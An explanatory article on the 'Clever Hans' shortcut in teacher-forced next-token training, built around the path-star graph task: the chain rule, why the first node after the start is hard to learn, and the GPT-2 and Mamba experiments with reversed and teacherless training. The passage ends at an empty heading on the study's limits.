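# The Clever Hans shortcut in next-token training and the path-star graph task

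## Next-token training and the path-star task

The Clever Hans shortcut is one way the standard training of language models can go wrong. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a small piece of text, from the tokens before it. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argued that on some problems this training teaches the model a trivial rule for continuing an answer whose beginning it already has, and that the model then fails to learn how to work the answer out. To demonstrate this, they designed the path-star task, a small puzzle in which the model must find the right route through a star-shaped graph. Although people find the puzzle easy, the models that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained in the usual way only guessed.

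The name comes from a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported 29 correct sums out of 31 when the questioner knew the answer and 3 out of 31 when nobody did. He traced the difference to a slight, involuntary jerk of the questioner's head that cued the horse to stop.

### Predicting one token at a time

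Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary such as a word, a part of a word or a number. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each entry in the vocabulary as the next token. It outputs nothing about the token after that. Single-token probabilities are nevertheless enough to fix the probability of a whole text, by the chain rule of probability. Write x for a problem and r₁, r₂, …, rₙ for the tokens of an answer. Then

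P(r₁, …, rₙ | x) = P(r₁ | x) × P(r₂ | x, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | x, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Suppose a model should answer "heads heads" half the time and "tails tails" the other half. It gives "heads" and "tails" a probability of 1/2 each as the first token, and then gives probability 1 to a repeat of whichever came up. The products come out at 1/2 for each wanted answer and zero for the mixed ones.

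The chain rule applies to any distribution over sequences, so a predictor with the right conditional probabilities can reproduce anything, including a story whose author settled the ending before writing the opening. The early probabilities must then account for the planning, because the probability of an opening has to reflect the endings it could lead to. As a defence of next-token prediction, this argument is incomplete. The chain rule guarantees that the right probabilities exist, but not that a given network can compute them or that it will learn them in training.

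"Next-token prediction" also covers two procedures, and much of Bachmann and Nagarajan's paper depends on keeping them apart. The training procedure is teacher-forcing. At position i the model receives the problem and the correct answer tokens up to rᵢ₋₁, and training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make the correct rᵢ more probable. Over all the training examples, it maximises the average of

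log P_θ(r₁ | x) + log P_θ(r₂ | x, r₁) + … + log P_θ(rₙ | x, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

This sum is the logarithm of the chain-rule product, so teacher-forcing raises the probability of the whole correct answer. It does so through n separate predictions, each made with the correct earlier tokens as input.

In use there is no correct answer to supply. The model draws a token y₁, adds it to its own input, draws y₂, and carries on:

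yᵢ is drawn from P_θ( · | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

This is autoregressive generation. The two formulas differ only in the tokens after the bar, which are the correct tokens r in training and the model's own tokens y in use. If the model gets the third token wrong in training, it still predicts the fourth from the correct third token. In use, the wrong token stays in the sequence, and the model conditions every later prediction on it.

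### Errors that compound

The best-known objection to next-token prediction is that small errors accumulate over a long answer. If a model picks a wrong token with probability ε at each step, it produces n tokens without an error with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to 18%, but it rises back to about 86% if the answer is ten times as long. Bachmann and Nagarajan trace versions of the argument to work on imitation learning and structured prediction from 2006 and 2010, and to a 2024 lecture by the computer scientist Yann LeCun.

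The arithmetic matters most where one wrong token ruins the answer, as in a route or a proof. A stronger version of the argument, called exposure bias, is that a model trained only on correct beginnings has not been trained to recover from a bad one, so a first mistake makes further mistakes more likely.

Both versions assume that ε is small, meaning that the model nearly always predicts the right next token when given the problem and a correct beginning. This is a strong assumption, because such a model has already learned the plan and only makes occasional errors in carrying it out. An external program could then help by checking the output, backing up after an error and trying another token.

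Bachmann and Nagarajan asked whether teacher-forcing could leave a model with a high error rate at some position even when every earlier token is correct and the problem is of the kind it trained on. They expected this to happen in what they call lookahead tasks, where the solver must work out a later token before it can choose an earlier one.

### The path-star graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. A path-star graph has d arms running outward from a start node, which is the only node they share. Each arm has l nodes, counting the start, so the graph has d(l − 1) + 1 nodes and d(l − 1) edges. The goal is the outermost node of a randomly chosen arm. The task is to write out that arm node by node, from the start to the goal.

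The model receives the graph as text. Each edge is written as a pair of node labels, with the node nearer the start first, and the pairs are listed in random order. The query follows the edge list and names the start and the goal. The model learns to produce the target, which is the arm from the start to the goal. It is not trained to predict the edge list or the query, since the labels are random.

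Most of these details rule out an easy way to find the answer. Because the arms have the same length and shape, nothing near the start distinguishes the right one. For this reason, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, chose the task over planning tests such as Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle on which shallow rules of thumb can earn a fair score. Without shuffled edges, a model could learn that the answer always sits at a certain place in the text, as Frydenlund (2024) points out in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*.

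Fresh random labels rule out plain memorising on all but tiny graphs. The original experiments drew labels from 0 to 99. For a graph with ten nodes and three arms, Frydenlund's formula gives about 1.9 × 10²⁰ ways to place the labels and pick a goal, while the training sets held only 200,000 examples. The training and test graphs in each experiment had the same d and l, so unfamiliar sizes can't explain a failure.

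*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by one of the task's inventors, describes the path-star task as adversarially designed to make next-token training fail. A failure on the task can therefore refute the idea that such training always learns an accurate predictor, but it does not show how often ordinary text poses a similar problem.

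### One graph worked through

Frydenlund gives a small example with d = 3 and l = 4. The start is 4, the goal is 7, and the arms are:

```
4 → 8 → 2  → 7
4 → 9 → 1  → 3
4 → 5 → 10 → 6
```

One possible text for this problem and its answer, leaving out the markers for the beginning and end of the sequence, is:

```
5 10 | 2 7 | 4 9 | 1 3 | 8 2 | 4 5 | 10 6 | 4 8 | 9 1 | / 4 7 = 4 8 2 7
```

A vertical bar closes each edge, the slash opens the query, and the equals sign marks the point where the answer begins.

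Working backward from the goal, 7, requires no choices. Only the edge "2 7" has 7 in second place, so 2 comes before 7. Only "8 2" has 2 in second place, so 8 comes before 2. The edge "4 8" then leads to the start, 4. Reversing this chain gives the answer, 4, 8, 2, 7.

Working forward from 4 is harder, because three edges begin with 4 ("4 8", "4 5" and "4 9") and nothing in those pairs shows which one to choose. Before it can write the second token of the answer, the solver has to follow the arms outward until one reaches 7, or trace the route back from 7 as before. The later tokens are easy, because only one edge begins with 8 and only one with 2. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) base their account on the fact that only the forward route passes through a junction.

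The solver's only real choice is thus the node right after the start, here 8, which the sections below call the first node. A solver that picks an arm at random and follows it correctly succeeds with probability 1/d, here one in three. This chance level is the baseline for every accuracy on the task.

Teacher-forcing turns the example into four predictions. The model must predict 4 from the problem alone, 8 from the problem and 4, 2 from the problem and 4 8, and 7 from the problem and 4 8 2. Only the prediction of 8 requires looking ahead, and the Clever Hans argument starts from how little the predictions after it require.

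The example also shows how this failure differs from compounding errors. A model that guesses the first node after the start and gets everything else right gives the correct arm a probability of 1 × 1/3 × 1 × 1 = 1/3, by the chain rule. The probability is still 1/3 if the arms grow to 40 nodes, because the whole loss comes at that one token. A model that errs on 1% of tokens, wherever they fall, would write a four-node arm correctly 96% of the time and a 40-node arm 67% of the time.

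Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no outer program can get a plan from a model that failed in training, which, taken literally, is too strong for a graph this small. A program that checked whether the finished arm ended at 7, and otherwise made the model start again with a different neighbour of 4, would succeed within three tries. But the program would be doing the search, and the model would still be unable to choose the right arm.

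### Arm lengths and prompt formats

From here on, d is the number of arms and l is the number of nodes on an arm, counting the start. Bachmann and Nagarajan use this convention in their experiments, where an arm has l − 1 nodes besides the start, but their definition of the task gives an arm l edges. Trainin and colleagues follow the experimental convention, and so does *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), with k for the number of arms. Frydenlund writes D and M for d and l. Xu and colleagues write k for the number of arms and m for the number of nodes after the start, so their m is l − 1, and the example above has a depth of 3 in their terms.

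An offset of one matters most on short arms. When l = 3, the first node is directly before the goal, so the model can find it with a single lookup. Xu and colleagues exclude such graphs because they require no lookahead, and Bachmann and Nagarajan list them among the cases that a model can easily learn. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) nevertheless centres its analysis on a graph with two arms of three nodes, and describes the choice of the middle node as "demanding genuine planning". The model does have to work back from the goal there, but only by one step, which is a weak test of planning. The paper's check on five arms of five nodes is better evidence.

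The layout of the prompt also varies, and such differences can matter a good deal in training. In the original task, the query follows the edge list, so a model reading left to right processes every edge before it reaches the goal. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) moves the query to the front. Trainin and colleagues drop the separators between edges. Xu and colleagues ask only for the first node, reasoning that the rest of the arm is trivial once that node is known.

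## The argument that teacher-forcing hides the plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher-forcing fails in two stages. Early in training, the model finds an easy way to predict most of the answer from the part it has already seen. They call this the Clever Hans cheat. It leaves one hard prediction, which they call the indecipherable token, and the model gets too little feedback to learn it.

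### The Clever Hans cheat

In the earlier graph, whose answer is 4, 8, 2, 7, teacher-forcing has already supplied 4 and 8 when the model predicts the third token, so the model can find the edge "8 2" and copy its other end. It can predict the fourth token in the same way, from the edge "2 7". Neither prediction uses the goal. On any path-star graph, the model can predict every node from the third onward by finding the edge that begins with the previous node and copying the node at its other end.

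Transformers, the networks behind most language models, learn rules of this kind easily. The rule resembles an induction head, a small mechanism in the network that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. The start and the goal are even easier because, as Frydenlund points out, a model can copy them from the query, where they always appear in the same places. The only node left is 8, the first node after the start, for which the rule gives three candidates and no way to choose between them.

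Every prediction that the cheat makes in training is correct. Given 4 and 8, the next node is 2, and a model that had solved the whole puzzle could use the same lookup. The cheat is harmful because the model no longer has to learn to work backward from the goal, 7. Without the cheat, it could predict 2 only by finding the node before 7, which takes one backward step. A second step leads to 8, so learning to predict 2 would teach the model half of the method for finding 8.

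Training on later nodes can help the model predict the first node because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, and later positions use what the network computed at earlier ones. An error at a later node can therefore change how the model processes the prompt. Once the model predicts 2 by looking up 8, almost no error remains at that node, so training on the target 2 no longer helps the model learn the backward step.

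The argument therefore holds only if the model learns the cheat before it learns to work backward. Bachmann and Nagarajan hypothesize that it does, because the cheat is much simpler. In support, Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks tend to learn simple predictive features first, and that these then deprive more complex features of gradient, the signal training uses to adjust the weights.

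### The loss that remains

Some arithmetic shows how little of the training signal concerns the choice of arm. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and its unit is the nat. Take a graph with d = 5 and l = 5, which has four nodes to predict after the start. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 100 possible labels has a loss of ln 100, or about 4.61 nats, on each of them, and 18.4 in total. A model that uses the cheat and guesses the arm gives the correct first node a probability of 1/5 and the other three a probability close to 1. Its total loss is

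ln 5 + 0 + 0 + 0 ≈ 1.61 nats

The model has removed 91% of the loss without planning. With two arms of 20 nodes, the same behaviour leaves less than 1% of the loss (ln 2, or 0.69 nats, out of 87.5).

The first node still produces a gradient. On each graph, training raises the score of the start node's neighbour whose arm ends at the goal and lowers the scores of the other neighbours. But these adjustments largely cancel out across graphs until the network computes something related to which arm ends at the goal. With a fixed training set, the model can also memorise the first node of each training graph. The training loss then falls towards zero on every node, but on new graphs the model still picks an arm at random.

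Bachmann and Nagarajan call the first node "indecipherable" even though the prompt fully determines it. They contrast their claim with an earlier proposal that some tokens are unlearnable from left to right because crucial information comes later in the text. In the path-star task, the model has all the information from the outset, but they argue that it lacks supervision, meaning feedback from target tokens, because the cheat has used up most of it.

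The first node is hard to learn in isolation, and the cheat does harm by leaving the model to learn it without help from the rest of the arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a model on the first node alone, with the rest of the arm removed from the answer, and it still did no better than guessing. This rules out the alternative explanation that the first node is easy to learn by itself and that the cheat traps the model in a bad solution.

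### Compounding errors and ordinary shortcuts

Bachmann and Nagarajan note that the cheat and compounding errors can each occur without the other. A model that has learned the cheat completes the arm almost perfectly when given the correct first node.

The cheat also differs from the shortcuts that researchers more often find in language models. A model may, for instance, guess the leading digits of a product from the leading digits of the two factors. Such a shortcut runs from the problem to the answer, and the correlation behind it is in the data however one trains the model. It tends to work on problems like those in training and to break on different ones, such as longer numbers. The Clever Hans cheat runs from one part of the answer to the next, so the model can use it only when something supplies the correct earlier part. It fails on new graphs of exactly the same size and shape as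 the training graphs. (Other researchers had already used the phrase "Clever Hans effect" for models that choose a multiple-choice option by its position, which is an ordinary shortcut.)

More data does not remove the cheat either. A larger sample may remove an accidental correlation, but the edge rule holds on every path-star graph. In 2025, Frydenlund trained models on 100 million freshly generated examples, and they still could not learn the standard task, even on graphs with nine nodes. But he attributed the failure to excess supervision that stops the model from learning the task in parts, and argued that a model can learn the task with the cheat still available.

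### Why one label teaches so little

A model has to take three steps back from the goal to find the first node on an arm of five nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan treat each step as a subroutine that the learner must pick from a set of candidates, C. One candidate might find the current node in the edge list and output the token just before it, while another might output the token three places before it.

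In the worked example, two correct steps lead from 7 to 2 and from 2 to 8. Suppose a model has learned the second step but gets the first wrong by looking three places back. The prompt begins "5 10 | 2 7", so the model goes from 7 to 10. The correct second step then takes it from 10 to 5, which is a neighbour of the start but on the wrong arm. Since the edges come in random order, the same mistake leads somewhere else on the next graph. A method with one correct step out of two is therefore no better than a guess, and the loss on the first node does not show that one of the steps was right.

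Proposition 3 of the paper turns this into a claim about search time. Suppose that a task requires s subroutines from C, and that changing any one of them completely changes each of the leading answer tokens. If the learner gets supervision only from those leading tokens, it needs time of at least the order of

|C|ˢ

The paper writes the exponent as l, where l counts edges. With ten candidates per step, an arm of five nodes takes three steps and gives 10³, or 1,000, combinations. An arm of 20 nodes takes 18 steps and gives 10¹⁸. If the learner got feedback on each step, it could work out the steps one at a time, in at most 30 trials for the shorter arm and 180 for the longer one.

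Theory on intermediate supervision also supports this argument. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that some composite problems that are unlearnable from the final answer alone become learnable when the intermediate results accompany the input. The proof covers problems that divide into a manageable number of simple subtasks, each depending on only a few earlier results. It does not fit the path-star task exactly, because its intermediate results come before the answer, while the later nodes of an arm come after the first node. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that this theory does not fully explain how a model could learn from steps it sees only in hindsight.

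### When the search is easier

In a remark, Bachmann and Nagarajan set out the conditions Proposition 3 depends on and the cases in which a model could still learn the first node. The most damaging exception applies to the path-star task itself. Every backward step on an arm is the same operation, so a learner biased towards repeating one subroutine would have only |C| possibilities to try, or ten in the example above. A standard transformer does not have this bias built in, because each layer has its own weights and has to learn the lookup separately, but nothing in the task rules the bias out.

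A network can compute the steps in parallel. It first works out which node lies one step back from each node, then combines these results to find the node two steps back, then four, and so on. Eighteen steps then take six rounds, and ten candidates per round give 1,000,000 combinations instead of 10¹⁸. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that such parallel solutions can break the assumption behind the proposition and make the task tractable. They reply that one could make the steps differ from one another, or find tasks that have no parallel solution.

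Pretraining is another exception. If a model was already trained on path-finding with the steps written out, it may have the whole backward search available as a single subroutine. Short arms also make the search small, especially at l = 3.

On tiny graphs, a model could succeed by memorising the order of the edges. Random labels make it impractical to store whole edge lists, but this method ignores the labels. If the model has seen an ordering before, with any labels, it can recall where the first node appeared in the text and copy the label now in that position. A graph with E edges has E! orderings, so the method needs a training set of about that size. For d = 2 and l = 5, the smallest graph in the original experiments, there are 8 edges and 40,320 orderings, so the 200,000 training examples would cover each ordering about five times on average. Models trained on that graph still guessed,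 so they did not learn the method even when the training set was large enough for it. For d = 5 and l = 5, there are 20 edges and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, far too many for a training set to cover.

### What has a proof

Bachmann and Nagarajan describe their arguments as empirical and conceptual, and say they have no formal proof. Proposition 3 follows almost directly from its assumptions, since a search without partial feedback has to try the combinations one by one. It is less clear that training a network is such a search, because gradient descent adjusts continuous weights by small amounts and does not pick whole subroutines from a list.

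*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives a more formal argument. It proves that once a model has perfected the cheat, the remaining task is at least as hard as computing parity, which means determining whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Gradient-based training is notoriously bad at learning parity over long strings.

The proof turns any string of bits into a graph with two arms. It starts with two rows of nodes, 1, 2, 3, 4 and −1, −2, −3, −4, and a start node, 0, linked to 1 and −1. Each bit controls the links from one column to the next. A 0 keeps both arms in their rows, and a 1 makes them swap rows. The string 101 gives

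```
0 →  1 → −2 → −3 →  4
0 → −1 →  2 →  3 → −4
```

If the goal is 4, the correct first node is 1, which means the number of ones is even. Changing any one bit would put 4 at the end of the other arm and make −1 the correct first node. A model that always finds the first node has therefore computed the parity of the string.

The reduction shows that the two tasks are related, but showing that training can't learn parity requires a separate result. Hu and colleagues cite a conjecture that learning parity takes a number of examples and computations exponential in the length of the string. Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite recent proofs that gradient descent has trouble with parity over the full string, which is a single fixed function. They note that most hardness theorems show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn, which leaves open whether a particular function is. They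 conclude that, through a reduction, the recent proofs show that composing steps over information in the prompt is hard to learn.

Even so, such results describe how difficulty grows with the length of the arm. An arm of five nodes corresponds to only three bits, or eight possible values, so an exponential bound can't by itself explain why models fail on graphs that small. Much of the difficulty there presumably comes from first having to discover the lookups among shuffled edges with random labels. Frydenlund calls it an open question why a model learns so little from a single target token. He earlier conjectured that the cause was the answer's sensitivity to one token, the goal, but his later experiments gave this conjecture little support.

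*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proved an exponential lower bound for a related task. The model must apply a chain of k permutations given in the prompt, alternating with k hidden permutations that it has to learn from the training data. The bound covers statistical-query learners, which see approximate averages over the data and are a common stand-in for gradient descent. If every training example has the full k steps, such a learner needs either exponentially many queries in k or exponentially high precision, and reaching that precision requires exponentially many examples. If the training data also include shorter chains, a transformer can learn the task from a number of examples polynomial in k.

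This bound supports the general idea that end-to-end training on long compositions can be intractable, but it does not apply directly to the path-star task, where nothing is hidden and every step is the same lookup. Wang and colleagues' task has a different hidden permutation at each step, so it lacks the repetition that weakens Proposition 3.

Composition is not always hard to learn in practice either. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a model can learn to predict the first node with that node as its only training target when the graph is stored in its weights rather than given in the prompt. The difficulty here is therefore in tracing an arm through a new graph each time.

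### The story-writing conjecture

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens in other lookahead tasks, and their main example is fiction. In one of their outlines, Alex and Bob are friends trying to defeat an evil king. Bob suddenly attacks Alex and fails. The reader learns only later that Bob was a double agent who, to keep the king's trust, obeyed an order to attack but failed on purpose. The author must have had this explanation in mind when writing the attack.

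Under teacher-forcing, a model predicts the explanation with the attack and Bob's confession already in its input. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it would learn to deduce the explanation from them, much as it predicts 2 from 8. The explanation would then no longer help the model learn why the attack comes where it does, and the attack would look arbitrary. A model trained this way on raw stories, however many, would produce arbitrary twists and then force explanations onto them.

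This is speculation, as Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge. They say the hypothesis is not straightforward to test, and that it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation. The analogy is also loose in an important way. On a path-star graph, each later node follows with certainty from the one before it, so the cheat brings the loss almost to zero. The first half of a novel narrows down the ending but does not determine it, so a model that has learned every easy deduction still makes errors from which it could learn about planning.

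In an online *FAQ* about the paper, Nagarajan concedes much of this. He writes that the striking failure requires paths that do not branch, and that language does branch. He also expects a model to solve the task if the training data mix graphs of varying complexity, since the easier ones would provide a curriculum. He does not consider it a counterexample if a current language model can solve the puzzle, because he is asking whether next-token training on demonstrations would teach a model a skill it does not yet have. He still claims that next-token training may be inefficient, wasting supervision that the data already contain, even where a model eventually recovers from the cheat.

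## The 2024 experiments on GPT-2 and Mamba

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested their argument on three models. Under standard training, each model chose an arm at random. They then reversed the order of the answer, hid the correct earlier nodes, or removed every target except the first node. The differences between these runs are their main evidence that the shortcut harms learning by using up supervision.

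### Models and training

For each graph shape, the experiments used the same 200,000 generated graphs throughout training. The main experiments covered graphs with two arms of 5 or 20 nodes each, and graphs with 5, 10 or 20 arms of five nodes each.

The smallest model, GPT-Mini, is a transformer with 12 layers and about 21 million parameters, and it was trained from scratch. GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 36 layers and about 770 million parameters. It was pretrained on a large body of web text and then trained further on the graphs. The third model, Mamba, was also trained from scratch but is not a transformer. A transformer can access every earlier token directly, while Mamba processes the tokens in order and carries forward a fixed-size summary. The Clever Hans argument concerns the training method rather than the network, so if it is correct, both kinds of model should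 fail.

Networks sometimes memorise their training data and begin to generalise only much later, a pattern known as grokking. To rule this out, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the smaller models for up to 500 epochs (passes through the data), or 100 million graph presentations. GPT-2 Large usually fitted its training data after about 10 epochs. The long runs rule out late generalisation only for the smaller models.

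### Accuracy near chance

In the test, the model wrote the whole arm from its own output, one token at a time, and an answer counted as correct only if every node was right. Under standard training, the scores (in percent) were as follows:

| Graph | Chance | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 2, l = 5 | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| d = 2, l = 20 | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
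| d = 5, l = 5 | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| d = 10, l = 5 | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| d = 20, l = 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

Leaving aside the graphs with 20 arms, a special case discussed below, every model scored close to chance. On two-arm graphs, making the arms four times as long hardly changed the score, as one would expect if the whole loss of accuracy comes from a single choice. When Bachmann and Nagarajan scored the first node by itself, on graphs with 2, 3, 5 and 10 arms, the models' accuracy was also about 1/d.

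The same models reached 100% on their training graphs, so they must have memorised the first node of each one. This takes little capacity, because a choice among ten arms carries about 3.3 bits. The choices for 200,000 graphs total about 660,000 bits, which is small compared with GPT-Mini's 21 million parameters.

Frydenlund notes that Bachmann and Nagarajan shuffled the edges only once, before training, so each graph appeared as exactly the same text in every epoch. This made memorising even easier. He repeated the experiment with 2 million graphs, a new shuffle in each epoch and a smaller transformer. He ran it 11 times for each number of arms from two to five, and all 44 runs failed. The models still overfitted, so this replication cannot show whether memorising or the difficulty of the task caused the failures. His later runs removed that ambiguity by using freshly generated graphs, which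 left nothing to memorise, and they failed too.

### Forcing a random first node

A score near 1/d suggests that a model picks an arm at random and then follows it correctly. To check this, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the trained model the graph, the query, the start node and a randomly chosen neighbour of the start, and let it continue. In the earlier example, where the goal is 7, they might supply 9, which lies on the arm 4, 9, 1, 3. A model that applies the edge rule would write 1 and 3, although that arm does not lead to the goal. The score on this test is the share of graphs on which the model followed the supplied arm to its end.

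On all shapes with up to ten arms, GPT-Mini and GPT-2 Large scored at least 99.7%. Mamba scored between 95.9% and 99.5%.

In training, the correct answer always ends with the goal, which the query names, so a model could have learned to copy the goal into the last place. GPT-Mini and GPT-2 Large relied on the edge rule even there. With ten arms, the random neighbour is on a wrong arm nine times out of ten, and both models followed the supplied arm to its end on 99.8% of these graphs. When that arm was wrong, they wrote its last node instead of the goal.

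This test shows that the models have learned the cheat, but not that the cheat caused the failure. A model that could choose the right arm might follow edges in the same way when placed on a wrong one. The test also measures only the finished model, so it can't show whether the model learned the cheat before or after any attempt to learn the first node. Testing whether the cheat caused the failure requires changing the training.

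To check for compounding errors, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave GPT-Mini the correct first node and measured how often it completed the arm without a mistake. Its accuracy barely fell, even on arms of 40 nodes. The chance of an error-free answer shrank exponentially along the arm, as expected if errors compound, but the error rate per node was so low that this chance was still very high at the end.

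### Reversing the answer

In the first intervention, the model learned to write the arm from the goal to the start. For the earlier example, the target becomes 7, 2, 8, 4. Teacher-forcing still reveals each correct earlier node, and the model can still find the next node by looking up one edge. This lookup now solves the problem because the backward route involves no choices.

On graphs with up to ten arms, every model scored at least 96.2%, and the two transformers scored at least 99.6%. In Frydenlund's replication, all of the reversed runs also succeeded.

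The two conditions use the same kind of graphs, amount of data, networks and teacher-forcing, and differ only in the order of the target. The failure with the standard order therefore can't come from an inability to read the shuffled edge list or from too few examples to learn a lookup.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also take the result to show that the models can learn the right-to-left solution by gradient descent. This is true only in a limited sense, because the reversal experiment shows that models can learn a single lookup, but not that they can learn to chain lookups internally. A model that writes the arm in reverse does one lookup for each token, and each node it writes becomes the input for the next lookup. A model that writes the arm forwards has to do the whole chain of lookups internally before it writes the first node.

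Reversal is also not a general fix. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite a 2024 study in which models trained on reversed natural language predicted the text less well than models trained in the normal direction. On the path-star task, the experimenter knows in advance which order makes the problem easy.

### Hiding the earlier nodes

Teacherless training keeps the answer in its normal order but replaces the correct earlier nodes that teacher-forcing would put in the input with a repeated dummy token. The targets are still 4, 8, 2, 7, but the model has to predict 2 without seeing 8, and 7 without seeing 2. The edge rule doesn't work here because the model has no previous node to look up. At inference, the model again predicts every node of the arm from only the graph, the query and dummy tokens. Monea, Joulin and Grave proposed the method in 2023 to make text generation faster, and Bachmann and Nagarajan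 adopted it to block the cheat.

For GPT-2 Large, the three kinds of training gave these accuracies in percent, with a dash where the results list no figure:

| Graph | Standard | Reversed | Teacherless |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 2, l = 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| d = 2, l = 10 | – | – | 98.8 |
| d = 2, l = 20 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| d = 5, l = 5 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| d = 10, l = 5 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
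| d = 20, l = 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

The rise from 19.4% to 99.0% on five arms of five nodes is the strongest result in the study. The model no longer sees the correct earlier nodes, but the network, task and targets are unchanged. Success here also requires more than success on the reversed task. A transformer can't use what it computes at later positions when it predicts an earlier token, so it must trace the arm back from the goal before it predicts the first node. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this requires computing and storing the whole arm internally.

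Teacherless training often failed, however, succeeding in 5 of 18 combinations of model and graph. GPT-Mini scored 99.9% on graphs with two arms of five nodes and 0% on every other shape, and Mamba scored 0% on all shapes. In most of the failures, the models could not fit even the training data, which Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute to the lack of any easy rule to start from.

Accuracy in these failures is zero rather than 1/d because a teacherless model does not get its own earlier choices as input, so it can't continue along an arm it has guessed. With two arms of five nodes, a model could narrow each of the three middle nodes down to the two candidates at that distance from the start. If it then guessed each one separately, it would write a correct arm 12.5% of the time. Mamba's 0% on that shape means that it had not learned to narrow down the candidates even this far.

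For GPT-2 Large, arm length seems to matter more than graph size. The model solved graphs with ten arms of five nodes but failed completely on graphs with two arms of 20 nodes, although the prompts are almost equally long (40 and 38 edges). Finding the first node after the start takes three steps back from the goal on a five-node arm and 18 on a 20-node arm. The model still scored 98.8% with arms of ten nodes, which require eight steps.

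It is less clear why GPT-2 Large succeeded where GPT-Mini failed, because GPT-2 Large is both larger and pretrained, and the experiments do not vary these separately. The difference may also be partly due to chance. In preliminary runs on modified versions of the task, Frydenlund found that whether a model solved it seemed to be random, so he repeated each of his experiments 11 times. Some of the scores of zero might therefore have been higher with another random starting point.

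### The order in which the nodes are learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tracked GPT-2 Large's accuracy on each node as it trained without a teacher on graphs with five arms of five nodes each. Accuracy rose first on the node just before the goal, then on the one before that, and last on the first node.

This order is what one would expect if the model learned to work backward from the goal, and it supports the idea that learning to predict later nodes can help a model find the first one. In his 2025 paper, Frydenlund attributes the success of teacherless training to the smaller subtasks it creates, rather than to blocking the cheat in itself. Both explanations fit these runs, because hiding the nodes blocks the cheat and also creates the subtasks. Researchers later developed other objectives that train a model to predict several future tokens, partly to get similar benefits without hiding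 the whole answer.

### Training on the first node alone

The remaining intervention is the run on the first node alone, in which the cheat has nothing to predict and the model still guesses.

Frydenlund worked from an early version of the paper that did not include the test, and ran it himself on his small transformer. All 44 runs failed. Bachmann and Nagarajan then reported the same result in the final version, which appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

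Together with the other runs, this result helps show how the cheat prevents learning. Under standard training, the model is trained on the later nodes but can predict them trivially, and it fails to learn the first node. When it is trained on the first node alone, it can't cheat, but it also gets no help from the later nodes, and it fails again. Teacherless training removes the cheat and keeps the later nodes as targets that take work to predict, and GPT-2 Large then succeeds on most graph shapes. Removing the cheat is therefore not enough, because the model also needs the supervision from the rest of the arm, which the cheat makes worthless. The runs can be explained without assuming that the cheat interferes with learning in any other way.

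Based on correspondence with one of the paper's authors, Frydenlund describes their position in similar terms. He calls the cheat a "red-herring" for the open question of why a model can't learn the first node by itself, because the cheat only explains how the model was left with so little supervision.

### Graphs with 20 arms

The results for 20 arms should be considered separately from the rest. A graph with 20 arms of five nodes has 81 nodes and 80 edges, twice as many edges as the next largest shape. Under standard training, all three models struggled to fit even the training data. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first node, all three scored 0% at following the arm from it. These models had not learned the cheat, so their failure is not evidence that the cheat causes models to fail.

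When the answer was reversed, GPT-2 Large reached 99.9% accuracy, while GPT-Mini and Mamba stayed at 0%. The reversed task requires no lookahead, so the two small models apparently could not learn to find a single edge in such a long list, at least with this amount of data and training.

GPT-2 Large's standard score on this shape, the share of attempts in which it wrote the correct arm, was 3.5%. If it chose among the 20 arms at random, it must have followed its chosen arm correctly about 70% of the time. But it scored zero when the experimenters chose the first node for it, which is difficult to reconcile with the standard score if both scores come from the same trained model.

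### Three-digit addition

Bachmann and Nagarajan also ran an experiment on adding three-digit numbers. Writing a sum from the leading digit, as people normally do, requires some lookahead because a carry can travel from the last column to the first. For example, 457 + 542 is 999, but 457 + 543 is 1000, so increasing the last digit of the problem by one changes every digit of the answer.

Addition is an easier test than the path-star task. A digit of the answer usually depends only on its own column and the next one, so a model can often be right without working through the whole sum. In the *FAQ*, Nagarajan cites this experiment to support his claim that next-token training can be inefficient, but one short arithmetic task isn't enough to estimate how much supervision such training would waste on ordinary text.

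### Limits of the study

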